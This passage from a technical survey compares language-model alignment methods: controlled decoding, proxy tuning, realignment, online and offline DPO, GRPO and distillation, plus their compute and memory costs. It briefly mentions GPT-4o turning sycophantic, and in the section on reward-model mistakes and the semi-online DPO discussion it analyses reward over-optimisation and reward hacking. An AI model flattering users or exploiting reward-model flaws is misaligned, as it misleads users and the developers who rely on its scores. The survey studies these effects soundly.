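A compromise is to generate several candidate blocks of, say, 16 or 32 tokens, keep the highest-scoring one, and continue from there. In tests by Mudgal and colleagues on a small PaLM 2 model, token-by-token control barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while choosing between blocks improved them substantially. Choosing between complete answers (best-of-n) still worked best. But when the reward was simply the length of the answer, six candidates per block matched best-of-50. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that aims to raise the lowest of several rewards, and reports that four candidates per 16-token block beat best-of-16.

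The prefix scorer also worked on other PaLM 2 models without retraining, and it could improve a model already trained with DPO. With that model, eight candidates per block gave about the same result as 32 did without DPO.

AdaSearch, from Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, generates more candidates for the early blocks. With a budget of 12 blocks, it might try six openings, then three, two and one continuations, instead of three each time. The idea is that the opening often decides whether an answer refuses, helps or goes wrong. The team compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 on eight models, at the same budget. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method beat the model's ordinary answer:

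| Model | Harmful questions: AdaSearch | Harmful questions: best-of-30 | School mathematics: AdaSearch | School mathematics: best-of-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0% | 79.7% | 39.9% | 32.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.7% | 83.0% | 77.2% | 53.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.7% | 79.0% | 19.1% | 21.7% |

AdaSearch lost only one of 32 comparisons, the one using Pythia on mathematics. This strong record is a little surprising, because the team found that a partial answer's score predicts the final score least well in the first block, where AdaSearch makes most of its choices. However, scores also vary most between candidates in that block, with about four times the variance of the fourth. The benefit of choosing among more varied openings seems to outweigh the less reliable scores.

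### Steering a large model with two small ones

A pair of small models, one fine-tuned and one not, can replace the reward model. A language model first gives every token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Proxy tuning, which *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) introduced, changes the logits of a larger model:

new logit = large model's logit + (small tuned model's logit − small untuned model's logit)

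Suppose the only candidates are "is" and "could", and the large model gives them logits of 2 and 1. It samples "is" 73% of the time. If fine-tuning lowered the small model's logit for "is" by 1 and raised its logit for "could" by 1, adding those changes to the large model's logits gives 1 and 2, and it samples "could" 73% of the time. The method needs the large model's logits but not its weights.

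The paper used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to steer larger Llama 2 models. The steered models beat the small chat model on every test except one for toxic text, where the difference was 0.1 percentage points. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) had already proposed the same arithmetic, called emulated fine-tuning. This method treats the difference between the two small models as a reward, as DPO does with the policy and the reference model. Steering gave the large model most of the gain in factual accuracy that fine-tuning it would have brought.

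The models normally have to share a vocabulary because the software adds their logits token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into predictions of single bytes. With this method, a pair of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters steered Llama-3.1-8B, and the steered model consistently beat both Llama alone and the small tuned model.

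Reward-shifted speculative sampling aims at the same combination but generates it faster. In ordinary speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, first train the draft model with DPO. The software then accepts each proposed token with probability:

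min(1, large model's probability / untuned draft model's probability)

Suppose the tuned draft model proposes "could". The large model gives this word a probability of 0.20 and the untuned draft model gives it 0.25, so the software accepts it 80% of the time and otherwise draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. Because the check uses the untuned draft model, it doesn't penalise words that DPO made more likely. If the tuned draft model were exactly optimal, the large model's output would be optimal too, but the team says this is hard to verify.

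A separate "gold" reward model scored the answers:

| Large model | Draft model | Large model alone | Best-of-n | Shifted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | OPT-125M | 3.21 | 3.28 (n = 5) | 3.88 |
| OPT-13B | OPT-350M | 3.13 | 3.49 (n = 5) | 4.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwama-0.5B | 5.63 | 6.37 (n = 10) | 6.14 |

It did worse than best-of-10 on Llama, the newest of the three large models, but used far fewer calls to the large model. Li and colleagues also warn that a small draft model aligned for one task may do poorly on others.

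### Changing β after training

A developer who has trained a model with one value of β can approximate the result of another. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) runs the reference model and the aligned model together and mixes their logits:

new logit = λ × aligned model's logit + (1 − λ) × reference model's logit

With λ = 0 the output comes from the reference model, and with λ = 1 from the aligned model. Other values imitate training with β/λ, so λ = 2 halves β and moves the output further from the reference model than training did. In the brain example, λ = 8 turns the optimum for β = 2 into the optimum for β = 0.25. The relation is exact for whole answers, but mixing the logits one token at a time only approximates it. The developer can choose a different λ for each user or task, or use the method to find a good β before training again.

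In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried λ = 2 on models trained with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.2% to 28.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 25.2% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rate fell for two smaller models, from 11.4% to 4.5% and from 8.4% to 4.5%. The paper gives those two models identical scores at λ = 2 on both AlpacaEval measures, so one entry may be a copying error.

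A large β leaves much of the reference model's bias in place, as the brain example showed, so a stronger setting can help. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) exaggerate the reward instead, giving the maximum to answers that score above a threshold and zero to those below it. They calculate the threshold for each prompt from a sample of the model's answers.

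Alignment-Aware Decoding, from Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), counters this bias by choosing the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. In the headache example, if DPO moved "is" from 0.60 to 0.45 and "could" from 0.25 to 0.40, the factors are 0.75 and 1.6, so the method picks "could" even though "is" remains more likely. A nonsense token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 would be chosen over both, with a factor of 10, so the method considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

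The team tested it on Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with six preference datasets. It earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations, ahead of ordinary decoding, best-of-2 and a form of emulated fine-tuning. Forty human raters preferred it in 58.7% of comparisons with ordinary decoding from the DPO model and 73.5% of those with best-of-2. Its advantage over ordinary decoding was smaller in the human ratings than in the reward model scores. Results were mixed with models trained by PPO.

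### Setting a limit on harm

When helpfulness and safety conflict, someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Lagrangian reward augmentation, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, lets the developer set a limit on average harm and works out the trade-off from that. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and selects answers by:

score = reward − price × cost

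If the weight on cost is 0.6, an answer with reward 3 and cost 4 scores 0.6, while a safer one with reward 2 and cost 1 scores 1.4 and ranks higher. To find the weight, the software samples answers to a small set of prompts and searches for the value at which the expected cost just meets the limit. The search is quick because a higher weight never raises the expected cost. A developer who changes the limit only has to repeat the search.

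The team tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. On Llama, best-of-n with the calibrated penalty balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other decoding methods. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of limit, did better than best-of-n. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the penalty made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness tended to rise and fall together. The limit applies only to average harm, so a single answer can still be very harmful.

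### Prompts and internal activations

The simplest form of control is to put the guidelines in the prompt. This needs no reward model, and the developer can change the text at any time, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Prompts can also help produce training data, as when Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude on answers written with extra instructions. This suggests that prompting can produce the right behaviour but developers would rather not depend on it.

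Activation steering changes a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For example, researchers can record activations for tactful and blunt answers, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. *AxBench* (2025) compared several such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma 2 models. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The task was to include a given concept in the answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about following guidelines.

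### Selecting for the reward model's mistakes

Over-optimisation can happen even when the weights don't change. The more answers a program samples, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model badly overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-n falls short of a good policy by an amount that grows with the square root of n. In such a case, going from 4 samples to 400 would make the guaranteed shortfall ten times as large.

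Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion than the earlier analysis. They measure win rate, or how often people prefer one answer over another, instead of average true reward, because developers usually see only these preferences. If the reward model ranks typical pairs of answers correctly most of the time, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate. Too large an n still does harm, so they propose a variant that penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model, and they prove that its performance does not decline as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) instead tunes n, or a similar setting, to stop before the true reward starts to fall.

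These remedies help when the reward model scores ordinary answers mostly correctly. If it consistently scores confident diagnoses higher, even best-of-2 sampling selects them more often, and sampling fewer answers reduces this bias without removing it.

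## Whether training needs fresh answers from the current model

RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, so with perfect training it would not matter whether the answers were fresh. Any difference must come from the limits of real training. The networks may be too limited, there may be too little preference data, or the answers in the dataset may be too unlike those the policy now writes.

### When RLHF and DPO reach equally good policies

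Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, begin by assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, then drop the assumption that each network can represent what it is supposed to learn. RLHF needs a reward model that can represent the true reward and a policy network that can represent the best policy, whereas DPO needs only the policy network.

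| | Policy network is adequate | Policy network is too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model is adequate | Both methods reach the best policy | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| Reward model is too limited | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

If the reward model is poor, RLHF trains a capable policy towards the wrong scores, while DPO learns directly from the preferences. If the policy network is limited, RLHF still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO finds the one that best fits the comparisons, which may be a different policy. The paper proves that online DPO, which uses fresh answers, can still do worse than RLHF in this case, even when the method for choosing pairs is carefully designed. But when the reward model and policy network are limited in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can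 beat both.

Limited data favour RLHF over DPO because a reward model only has to score finished answers. A DPO policy also has to learn, at each token, how good the reference model's completion is likely to be from there. After "It", for example, the probabilities of "is" and "could" must reflect all the answers that might follow. This can turn a simple reward into a complicated target. In one constructed task with two-token answers, the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's can shrink only in proportion to d/n. If k is 10 and d is 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000. However, the better rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute, and the guarantee for a practical one is much weaker.

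Small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than online DPO when Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they weakened the reward model instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, especially when data were scarce.

Comparisons from 2024 mostly favoured online training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that PPO outperformed DPO on Llama models when the reward signal was perfect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained models with both methods on the same preference data and found that PPO could do better with a good reward model. Tang and colleagues found that online methods outperformed offline ones at equal KL divergence from the reference model.

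Comparing PPO with DPO changes both the loss and the source of the answers. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) kept the loss the same, using DPO to train a model that predicts protein structures. With a budget of 100 scored samples, online DPO, which draws samples from the model as it improves, did about as well as offline DPO. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.708 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget.

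### Refreshing the answers every few steps

The most informative test on language models is Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Every run started with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to train and one to generate answers. The researchers copied the trained model's weights to the generator after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1. Larger values of s, with periodic copying, give semi-online DPO. In offline DPO, the generator keeps its original weights throughout.

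The team ran the comparison on two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each preference pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For ordinary requests users had sent to ChatGPT, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on Math500 (a set of competition problems) and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two judges.

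| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

How recent the answers were mattered much more than the choice of loss. On Math500, offline DPO scored about five points below online DPO, but the online and semi-online methods are hard to tell apart because the standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points. On AlpacaEval, online DPO beat offline DPO by more than 20 points and also beat GRPO. GRPO came first on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, scoring 54.3 to online DPO's 50.4 and offline DPO's 38.2. Variants of the loss made little difference. On mathematics,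 neither pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one nor combining the DPO and GRPO losses helped.

Offline DPO did worse even though its answers came from the same starting model. They went out of date only because training changed the policy. This probably explains why occasional synchronisation works so well. With s = 10, the weights used to generate an answer are never more than nine updates old, and a few small updates barely change the answers the model tends to produce. If the policy develops a new fault, training can start to penalise it after the next synchronisation. DPO can also tolerate slightly old answers because its loss does not assume that the current policy generated them.

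Semi-online training also has a practical advantage: the generating model can produce all the answers for the next s updates in parallel. But on the chat task, s = 100 was too unstable to use, at least with the team's settings. The chat results also depend on one reward model that favoured long answers. The team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this, but some of the online gain may still come from exploiting the reward model's biases.

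### Two results in favour of offline training

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web over many steps, do not need online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 33,000 recorded searches, then applied offline DPO with 21,000 preference pairs. The closest online-trained model in their tests is WebExplorer, which also has 8 billion parameters.

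| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer, online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each model scores higher on three of the six benchmarks, but different groups built them with different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fresh answers. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from its supervised data, and DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points. Reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of another agent, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-V2, from 28.3 to 44.1, but hardly changed the scores of a third, DeepDive-9B. OffSeeker is good evidence that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but much weaker evidence that online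 training would not have improved it.

Some of the reasons for staying offline are specific to tasks that use live web search. When Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO on a similar model, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Websites also change during training, and bursts of searches can exceed the provider's limits.

A more direct contradiction comes from Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) at Amazon. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, they report that with 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, DPO reached 78% accuracy and GRPO only 48%. With 500 problems, DPO reached 74% and GRPO 70%. They blame sparse rewards for GRPO's result, and think that training increasingly produced groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect, from which GRPO learns nothing. DPO had a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem from the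 start, even for problems the model could seldom solve by itself.

This is an advantage of a fixed dataset, but it seems unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. The starting model solved 37% of the problems on average, so many groups should have contained both right and wrong answers. Uninformative groups can stall learning, but they don't clearly explain why GRPO did so much worse with 7,500 problems than with 500. Lanchantin's team also scored answers simply as right or wrong, skipped the prompts where all the answers got the same reward, and found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well.

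Tuning and measurement are more likely explanations. The runs used default settings, small batches and a limit of 512 tokens, which would cut off many long solutions before they reached an answer. The meaning of "accuracy" in this comparison is also unclear. Elsewhere in the paper, it is the share of problems for which the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. DPO trains the model to do almost exactly that, whereas GRPO trains it to write correct solutions.

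The paper also shows how sensitive DPO is to its settings. On another model, the best accuracy rose from 50% with a frozen reference model to 73% when Xu and colleagues replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. In the Meta experiments, some of the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model along with the model generating answers, so part of their lead over offline DPO may have come from the newer reference.

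Fresh answers seem to make training less sensitive to its settings. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to produce audio settings in a fixed format. With offline DPO, the model broke the format when the KL coefficient was low. With GRPO, which trains on fresh answers, it followed the format 100% of the time even without a KL penalty, because each malformed answer it wrote earned a reward of −1.

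### On-policy distillation

In 2026, fresh answers acquired another use. Many developers now train separate specialists from one starting model, for instance in mathematics, programming and safety, then merge their skills by on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and a specialist, called the teacher, reads it and gives its own probabilities for every next token. Training then reduces the KL divergence of the student's distribution from the teacher's at each position:

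loss at one position = sum over tokens of p · log(p/q)

Here p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. Suppose that after "It", the student gives "is" 0.6 and "could" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.6 × log 3 + 0.4 × log 0.5, or about 0.38. Every token gets its own correction, whereas GRPO would give the whole answer one score. If the student has already written "It is a", the teacher can still give a high probability to a good continuation, such as "common symptom of several conditions". A dataset of the teacher's answers would contain few openings that bad. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not simply fine-tuning on answers from its twelve specialists.

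*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the multi-teacher version began with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and spread to DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilling both into the final model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists this way, without using rewards in the merging step.

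Fresh answers alone recover surprisingly little of what specialist models learned. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) merged six specialists that had moved far from their common starting point and measured how much of their average gain the merged model kept.

| Method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% |
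| Distillation on the specialists' answers | 24.2% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 79.8% |
| Full recipe | 97.0% |

Distillation on the specialists' answers used the same loss as plain on-policy distillation, so switching to fresh answers accounts for only about six percentage points of the improvement. The rest came from other changes. Liang and colleagues started from an average of all the models' weights, chose questions that a specialist could answer and the student could not, and gave each specialist equal influence. They also used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit drift, and ended with a short round of training on the skills that still lagged. The percentages make small differences look large, since the specialists averaged 73.7 on the benchmarks and the original student 70.1.

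Several groups report that stored answers can work as well as fresh ones, or better. During reinforcement learning, each specialist model produces many rollouts that developers normally discard. In *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), a student fine-tuned on these rollouts in their original order scored 57.6, compared with 51.5 when the same method used the student's own rollouts. The specialists' tasks took many steps, so the student may rarely have completed them on its own. *REGEN* (2026) also reuses specialists' rollouts and comes close to on-policy distillation at a much lower cost.

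Training on stored answers requires storing enough of the teacher's probabilities with them. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that storing only the teacher's probability for each token in the recorded answer left a search agent worse than before training. Also storing the probabilities of alternative tokens at selected positions gave results comparable to online distillation. The direction of the KL divergence matters too. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied it separately from the source of the answers. The usual loss, which weights tokens by the student's probabilities, worked better on the student's own answers. The opposite direction, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, gave good results whichever model had written the text.

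### Fresh answers and forgetting

Training on a new task can damage abilities that a model already had. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. For the same improvement on the new task, GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

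Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one near the starting model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.3, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.6. Rewarding correctness raises the probabilities of the correct answers to 0.75 and 0.25, keeping their ratio, at a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. Fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only the second answer pushes that answer's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 2.30. Both methods reach the same accuracy, but fine-tuning moves the model much further. In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. For the language models, it explained 71%.

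Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the science questions to find out which feature of GRPO protected the model's old abilities. The first fine-tuned the model only on its own freshly sampled correct answers, and the model forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. The second, SimPO on fixed data, also penalises wrong answers, and the model forgot about as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning. So the protection came from the fresh answers, not the penalties.

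Sampling during training is not strictly necessary, though. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to lie as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes much less forgetting when the model writes new training answers at the start of each epoch (pass through the data). Answers from the initial model alone were not enough, but refreshing them occasionally gave much of the benefit, as with semi-online DPO.

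These findings come from small and moderate-sized models, and online training does not always preserve earlier abilities. After Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO only on chat requests, their model's Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. One possible reason is that a reward model can keep moving the policy towards higher scores, whereas a program that marks answers right or wrong stops changing the policy once the answers are right. Training on mathematics and chat together avoided the loss. The resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, slightly above the 62.8% on AlpacaEval after training on chat alone.

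## How much memory and computation each method needs

Online methods must generate answers during training, and some methods also run a reference model, a reward model or a value model on every answer. Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate of how much computation each of these steps needs. How long each step takes is harder to predict, because chips run much less efficiently when generating text than when training on it.

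### Operations per token

A network with N parameters uses each parameter for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. These two calculations take about 2N FLOPs each, which brings training to about 6N per token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion FLOPs to process a token and 48 billion to train on it.

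| Step | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | – | – | 2N | 2N |
| Run the reference model | – | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Run the reward model | – | – | 2N | 2N |
| Run the value model | – | – | – | 2N |
| Train the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Train the value model | – | – | – | 6N |
| Total per answer token | 6N | 8N | 12N | 20N |

The figures in the table apply when every model has N parameters and training uses each answer once. They exclude the prompt's tokens and the extra computation for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones.

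The computation per prompt also depends on the number of answers. With 500-token answers, SFT on one answer takes 3,000N operations and DPO on a pair takes 8,000N. PPO takes 10,000N if it samples one answer, and GRPO takes 48,000N with a group of eight. GRPO therefore uses less computation than PPO per token but can use nearly five times as much per prompt.

Common variations change these totals a lot. If a program checks the answers and the developer drops the KL penalty, GRPO needs neither the reward model nor the reference model, and its computation falls to 8N per token, the same as DPO's. If PPO trains on each answer four times, its computation rises to 56N per token.

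The DPO column also leaves out the computation needed to make the pairs. Suppose a developer generates five answers to each prompt, scores them all, and trains on the best and the worst, as Meng and colleagues did. If the generating and scoring models also have N parameters, generating and scoring each token takes 4N operations, and training takes another 8N for each token of the two chosen answers. For answers of T tokens, the total is 36NT per prompt, compared with 60NT for GRPO on all five. The developer can also generate the DPO dataset in advance and reuse it in later runs.

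*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed analysis that agrees with these totals. Its formulas for PPO and GRPO include the same steps, and also treat the backward pass as about twice as much computation as the forward pass. For DPO, its main table includes the policy's forward pass twice, which would give 10N, but its summary formula includes it once, which gives 8N. One forward pass is enough because the software can use it to compute both the loss and its gradient.

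According to their formulas, attention adds less than 2% to the computation in a forward pass when the prompt and answer total 1,000 tokens, and about 50% when they total 32,000. These figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The simple table's estimates are therefore reasonable for chat answers but too low for long chains of reasoning.

### Memory

In a common set-up, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser take 8. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes each. For models with 8 billion parameters, this gives:

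| Method | Trained models | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | – | 128 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 144 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 160 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 288 GB |

SFT would need at least two 80 GB chips, and PPO at least four. The same arithmetic gives 112 GB for SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is consistent with the figure of over 100 GB in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026).

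These totals leave out activations, which the software stores during the forward pass for use in the backward pass. They also leave out the cache that a model keeps during generation to avoid reprocessing the earlier text for every new token. By Besta and colleagues' formula, this cache takes about 17 GB for a single 32,000-token answer from the model described above, slightly more than the model's weights. Many newer models share cached data between parts of the attention mechanism, which makes the cache several times smaller, but it still limits how many long answers a chip can generate at once.

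Memory is easiest to save on frozen models. Developers can store these models at lower precision or run them on other chips. With DPO, they can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload it. Models being trained are harder to shrink, but developers often move the optimiser's data to CPU memory and recompute activations instead of storing them.

### Why generation takes most of the time

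Generation accounts for 2N of GRPO's 12N, or 17% of the arithmetic, but takes most of the time. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), it took 58% to 71% of each step's time for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that generation takes 70% to 80% of the time in typical runs. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a smaller share of a model's training FLOPs than of its GPU-hours.

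Generating an answer takes longer than training on it, partly because a model can train on all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to generate them one after another. For each new token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. A chip that reads 3.2 trillion bytes per second takes 5 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.04 milliseconds at 400 trillion operations per second, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. At 5 milliseconds per token, a 10,000-token answer takes at least 50 seconds.

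Generating many answers together solves much of this problem, because the chip reads the weights once per step for all of them. With 100 answers, the arithmetic takes about 4 milliseconds per step, close to the time needed to read the weights. But short answers finish first, and soon the chip is reading all its weights to extend only a few long ones. In the Qwen2.5 run, 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds, and the last one took 88 seconds. In a larger set-up described in *BatchGen* (2026), finishing the last eight or fewer of 256 answers took 30% to 80% of the generation time.

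Some remedies make long answers finish sooner. *Beat the long tail* (2025) uses speculative sampling for the last few answers, when the chips have spare capacity to check several drafted tokens at once. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes a system that moves unfinished answers to less busy chips and stops a few of them early. The system shortened the whole training step by 21% with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, and by 22% with a limit of 16,000.

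Developers can also start more answers than they need and discard the unfinished ones once the batch is full. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming tasks this way and discarding 60% of the answers started. Discarding the slowest answers probably also biases training towards problems with short solutions.

Even so, the 64 chips that updated the weights were idle 30% of the time, although another 192 were generating answers. In a run with a different model, GLM-5, the training chips were idle 74% of the time because the tasks were too easy. On 55% of the problems, every answer in the group was correct, which gave GRPO no training signal, so the software filtered those problems out. The 12N in the table is the computation for each token that reaches the update, so it leaves out the computation these runs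 used to generate the many tokens that never did.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, because each is fast at its own job. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer because they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. These differences build up over many layers.

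The two programs usually give a token similar probabilities, but Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. Even fully synchronous training is not strictly online, because the policy that generates the answers differs a little from the one being trained.

Truncated importance sampling, the usual correction, weights each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 gets a weight of 1.2. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects for the difference in each token's probability but not for the difference in the probability of the text before it. Correcting for the whole answer would mean multiplying all the ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the product would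 be about 21,000, and that one answer could dominate the update.

*RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple's engineers tried to remove the difference between the probabilities computed during generation and those computed during training. They recomputed the probabilities of each answer with the training program, and made that program carry out its operations in an order closer to the one used for generation. Without this step, the gap between the two sets of probabilities had sharp spikes, which coincided with unstable learning. The extra work slowed the whole process by less than 10%, because generation was the bottleneck.

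### Asynchronous training and stale answers

In synchronous training, the generating chips finish a batch, the training chips update the weights, and each group is idle while the other works. Asynchronous training runs both at once. The generating chips keep producing answers and load new weights from time to time, sometimes in the middle of an answer. The drawback is that the policy being trained on an answer may be newer than the policy that generated it. The number of updates between the two is called staleness. An answer begun with version 100 of the weights and used to update version 104 has a staleness of 4.

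Developers normally limit how many updates old a generated response can be and discard anything older. Zhou's team at Apple trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, and the chips generating responses loaded new weights every 16 updates. When the team raised the limit from 16 updates to 32, the average step fell from 75 seconds to 45, and the reward rose about as much per step. With a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten training problems, using much older responses slowed learning so much that training took longer overall.

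*GAC* (2026) reports less favourable results for ordinary GRPO, which lost accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed during training at 32. With the paper's own method, which controls how gradients align during training, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% on reasoning tests at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% with synchronous training.

The size of the updates may explain part of this disagreement, because thirty-two small updates can change a policy less than eight large ones. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that, for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to staleness. Doubling the staleness would therefore require roughly halving the learning rate. Training may then need more steps, which would offset some of the time saved per step.

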